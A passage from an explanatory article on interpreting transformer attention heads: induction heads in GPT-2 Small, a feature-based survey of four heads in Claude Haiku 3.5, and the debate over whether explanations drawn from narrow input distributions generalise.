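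The estimate also gives every function equal weight. A head counts as polysemantic whether 99% of its effect comes from induction and 1% from something else, or its effect is split equally between two functions.

The survey is more convincing where it led to a hypothesis that the researchers could test separately. GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in layer 5. The features for head 5.1 suggested that it needs a match of at least two tokens, while head 5.5 often works with one. In a test on repeated random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from less than 0.3 with a one-token match to more than 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5's average attention was already 0.7 with a one-token match.

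The researchers then took passages from the training data with longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. Both are induction heads, but a hypothesis based on one matching token would describe head 5.5 much better than head 5.1, and that difference would matter in a keep-only test.

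### Tracing attention to features

Heads are harder to survey than neurons because a neuron has one activation at each token, while a head has a weight for every pair of positions and two separate circuits. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to help with this and used it on four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5. A researcher chooses a head from a plot of scores, browses the passages where its attention is strongest, and then looks for the features responsible for a particular attention weight.

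The last step uses a dictionary of 10 million features, which serves the same purpose as a sparse autoencoder's. Each vector in the residual stream is approximately a sum of feature directions d_a, each multiplied by its activation f_a. Because the attention score is x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j), it splits into one term for every pair of features:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)

A large positive term means that feature a at the current position and feature b at the earlier position together increase the head's attention to the earlier position. A similar sum divides the head's output among features.

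Induction heads show how surveying attention patterns helps. In Haiku 3.5, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One of the looser heads attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even when "gleam" has not appeared before. The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raises the output score of a line break, just as a literal induction head raises the output score of the token it attends to.

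The loose matching therefore happens entirely in the QK circuit. The researchers found other heads that match words across languages, match opposites, pair the first item of one list with the first item of another, or match "aunt" with "uncle".

### Three behaviours in a line-width head

Earlier work had found an early-layer head that helps the model keep track of how long a line of text is. It attends from each line break to the previous one. When Luger and colleagues looked at the head's attention on a broad range of text, they found two more behaviours:

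- **Years.** The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and three digits, and the head attends from the digits to the "1". In 1776, it attends from "776" to "1".
- **Divided words.** The head attends from a later piece of a long word to an earlier piece, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

A head can process different tokens in similar ways, so what seem to be three behaviours may be one. To check, the researchers selected the token pairs where the head wrote the most and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. The researchers treat this analysis as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because directions with a lot of variation need not affect the attention score.

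The researchers found that the three behaviours covered most of the examples they read, but they give no count. They suggest a stronger test: construct three heads that each perform one behaviour, and check whether the three together reproduce the original head's output. This would be close to a keep-only test with three mechanisms.

Even the simplest of the behaviours had an exception. When the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This limit had not shown up in the attention patterns or the features. The exception covers 13 of the 1,000 years, but 1987 to 1999 are probably much more common in web text than most of the others. A rule that ignores the exception would be right for about 99% of the years but could be wrong for a larger share of the times a year appears in text.

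### An answer-selection head without a precise description

Earlier research found that the next head attends to the correct answer in multiple-choice questions and copies its label. Its strongest examples included no multiple-choice questions, so it looked like another head with several unrelated functions. But its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, so principal component analysis did not help identify separate functions.

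The features suggested that the head has one general function. In each example that Luger and colleagues examined, its OV circuit copied content from the attended token, and its QK circuit matched a feature for content that the model had marked as relevant with a feature for being about to produce that content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content is the correct answer. The same arrangement appeared, with entirely different features, in a sentiment classification example and in a dialogue between two speakers.

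To see whether these cases were related within the head, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key weights and looked for other features that pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in contexts well beyond multiple choice. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the grouping comes from the head's weights. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, all the closest features concerned years.

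Their best guess is that the head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They had examined only a handful of examples, and they write that they lack a "crisp enough hypothesis" to validate. With a precise description, they or another model could check every example in the dataset and find the ones that don't fit. "Attends to relevant content" is too loose for this, because a reader who has seen where the head attends can find a reason to call almost any token relevant. A testable description would have to identify the token in advance.

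Kissane and colleagues proposed that a feature they found in a two-layer model activates when the current token appeared earlier and was followed by "board", so that induction would predict "board". This description is precise enough for a program to check anywhere in a corpus. Nearly all the strong activations met the condition. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places that met the condition but did not activate the feature, and read them all. "Board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them, often because another token was more plausible.

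The answer-selection head also casts doubt on the 90% estimate for GPT-2 Small. The autoencoders behind that estimate give each feature a single output direction. Luger and colleagues point out that this splits a function into many features if it writes in many directions, as copying does. A reader can easily recognise those features as one family if they all have the form "this token comes next by induction". But a head whose top ten features covered multiple choice, sentiment and dialogue would probably look polysemantic, although Luger and colleagues suspect that the answer-selection head has only one function.

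### A rule that fits constructed sentences better than the corpus

The fourth head is in the middle layers and attends mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues first suspected that it links things that belong together, but one passage contradicted this. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" rather than "Nets", the team he is better known for. In sentences they wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list.

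They then generated 185 sentences that each name five cities and state that all are in one country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

The head's weights help explain the result. The researchers calculated a query vector for each country and a key vector for each city, and subtracted the average from each. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17. The head therefore lowers attention to members of the same set, which the researchers call same-set suppression. The foreign city stands out because the head does not suppress it.

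When they checked this rule against the corpus, it did not fully fit. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region, with no odd one out. The 185 sentences are also a narrow task, so the 98% result is open to the same doubt as any label based on a template. It also measures only where the head attends, not how the head affects predictions.

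The researchers explained part of one puzzling example. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the score paired a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" with a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written the Zambian features to the position of "a", a connection that someone reading only the text could not have found.

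To test this explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 for "Zambia" and 0.10 for its capital, Lusaka, as same-set suppression predicts. The median for the 51 other African countries they tried was 0.27, well above the figure for Zambia but far below the original, so being a different country explains only part of the head's attention from "Ivory". The roles also differ from those in the constructed sentences, where the country attended to the city that did not belong. In this text, the country is the one that does not belong, and it attends to a position with Zambian features.

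### The dispute over narrow distributions

Whether a survey is necessary depends partly on how far researchers can trust an explanation based on narrow inputs. A 2023 discussion of one-layer transformers turned into a debate about this question. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had described one-layer attention-only models as collections of bigrams and skip-trigrams that researchers can read directly from the weights. A skip-trigram is a rule connecting an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely to come next.

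Shlegeris objected that such models can do more than this, because a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others. He imagined a model that has to predict the last letter of four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Each earlier letter is followed by T half the time and F half the time, and no sum of separate skip-trigrams can solve the task, but two heads can. If B is present, the first head attends only to B and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C and promotes T, or to D and promotes F. The second head attends only to A and writes nothing if A is present. Otherwise it attends to C and promotes F, or to D and promotes T.

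In the first head's weights, C promotes T, but this rule has no effect when B is present. Surveys that look at one pair of tokens at a time would not detect this kind of interaction. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they have studied only individual pairs, so they would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between tokens.

More broadly, Shlegeris was sceptical of attempts to understand a model without reference to the text it receives. For example, a head might suggest related nouns in news articles but switch off in Python files by attending to keywords and writing nothing. Its weights would still contain the rules about nouns, and one could learn only from the data that those rules never operate in code.

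The main replies came from Christopher Olah, a co-author of the framework paper, who also told the story about arithmetic. He defended the original account of induction heads, but he welcomed the example, which he called competition between skip-trigrams, and agreed that researchers should use data. He compared choosing an explanation to choosing between a table of how strongly each protein binds and a list of which proteins block others in practice. The list is simpler, but only the table lets you predict what happens in unusual conditions.

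Olah wants explanations of the first kind so that he can tell whether models will be safe on unfamiliar inputs. An incomplete general explanation worries him much less than one that holds on a narrow set of inputs and misleads elsewhere. Real models seem to use superposition, in which many features share the same components, so broader text can activate functions that the narrow prompts never did. By the same argument, an explanation could account for all of a head's effect on OpenWebText and still fail on other kinds of text. Olah accepts explanations based on the full training data only reluctantly, and only with a strong theoretical reason to expect them to generalise.

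Another participant replied that the account of induction heads also described what some heads do on particular inputs, although induction is far more common than two-name sentences. Olah answered that most induction heads do at least primarily perform induction. His main evidence was an informal survey of their behaviour on many random examples, and he conceded that a head with one function is hard to distinguish from a head with one strong function and several weak ones. *Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the standard account is mostly true but incomplete or covers only a small part of what these heads do.

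Defenders of narrow inputs made a more limited case. A Redwood researcher argued that they are useful when a model behaves strangely on them and someone needs to explain it, though he expected the explanation to involve the model's behaviour on broader text. By default, he would instead train a small model on the chosen inputs and interpret that. Olah also leaned towards this approach, because a model trained only on the narrow inputs has not learned functions for other text that a study of those inputs would miss.

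The drawback is that the small model may solve the task differently. Researchers have trained a one-layer model with two heads that completes a symbolic version of the two-name task perfectly, whereas GPT-2 Small uses a chain of heads across several layers.

In a separate discussion, Conmy, who co-wrote *Interpretability in the Wild*, defended the paper's explanation by saying that it "generalises fairly well". He cited its success with adversarial examples, sentences designed to exploit the proposed mechanism. This is better evidence than accuracy on the original templates, but it does not show that the explanation holds on ordinary text.

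Kissane and colleagues later found that part of the mechanism depends on a detail of the templates. At the second "John", some heads write a signal about where the first "John" was, but Wang and colleagues had not established what the signal contained. Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at that position with outputs from altered sentences. When they changed the names and added filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.
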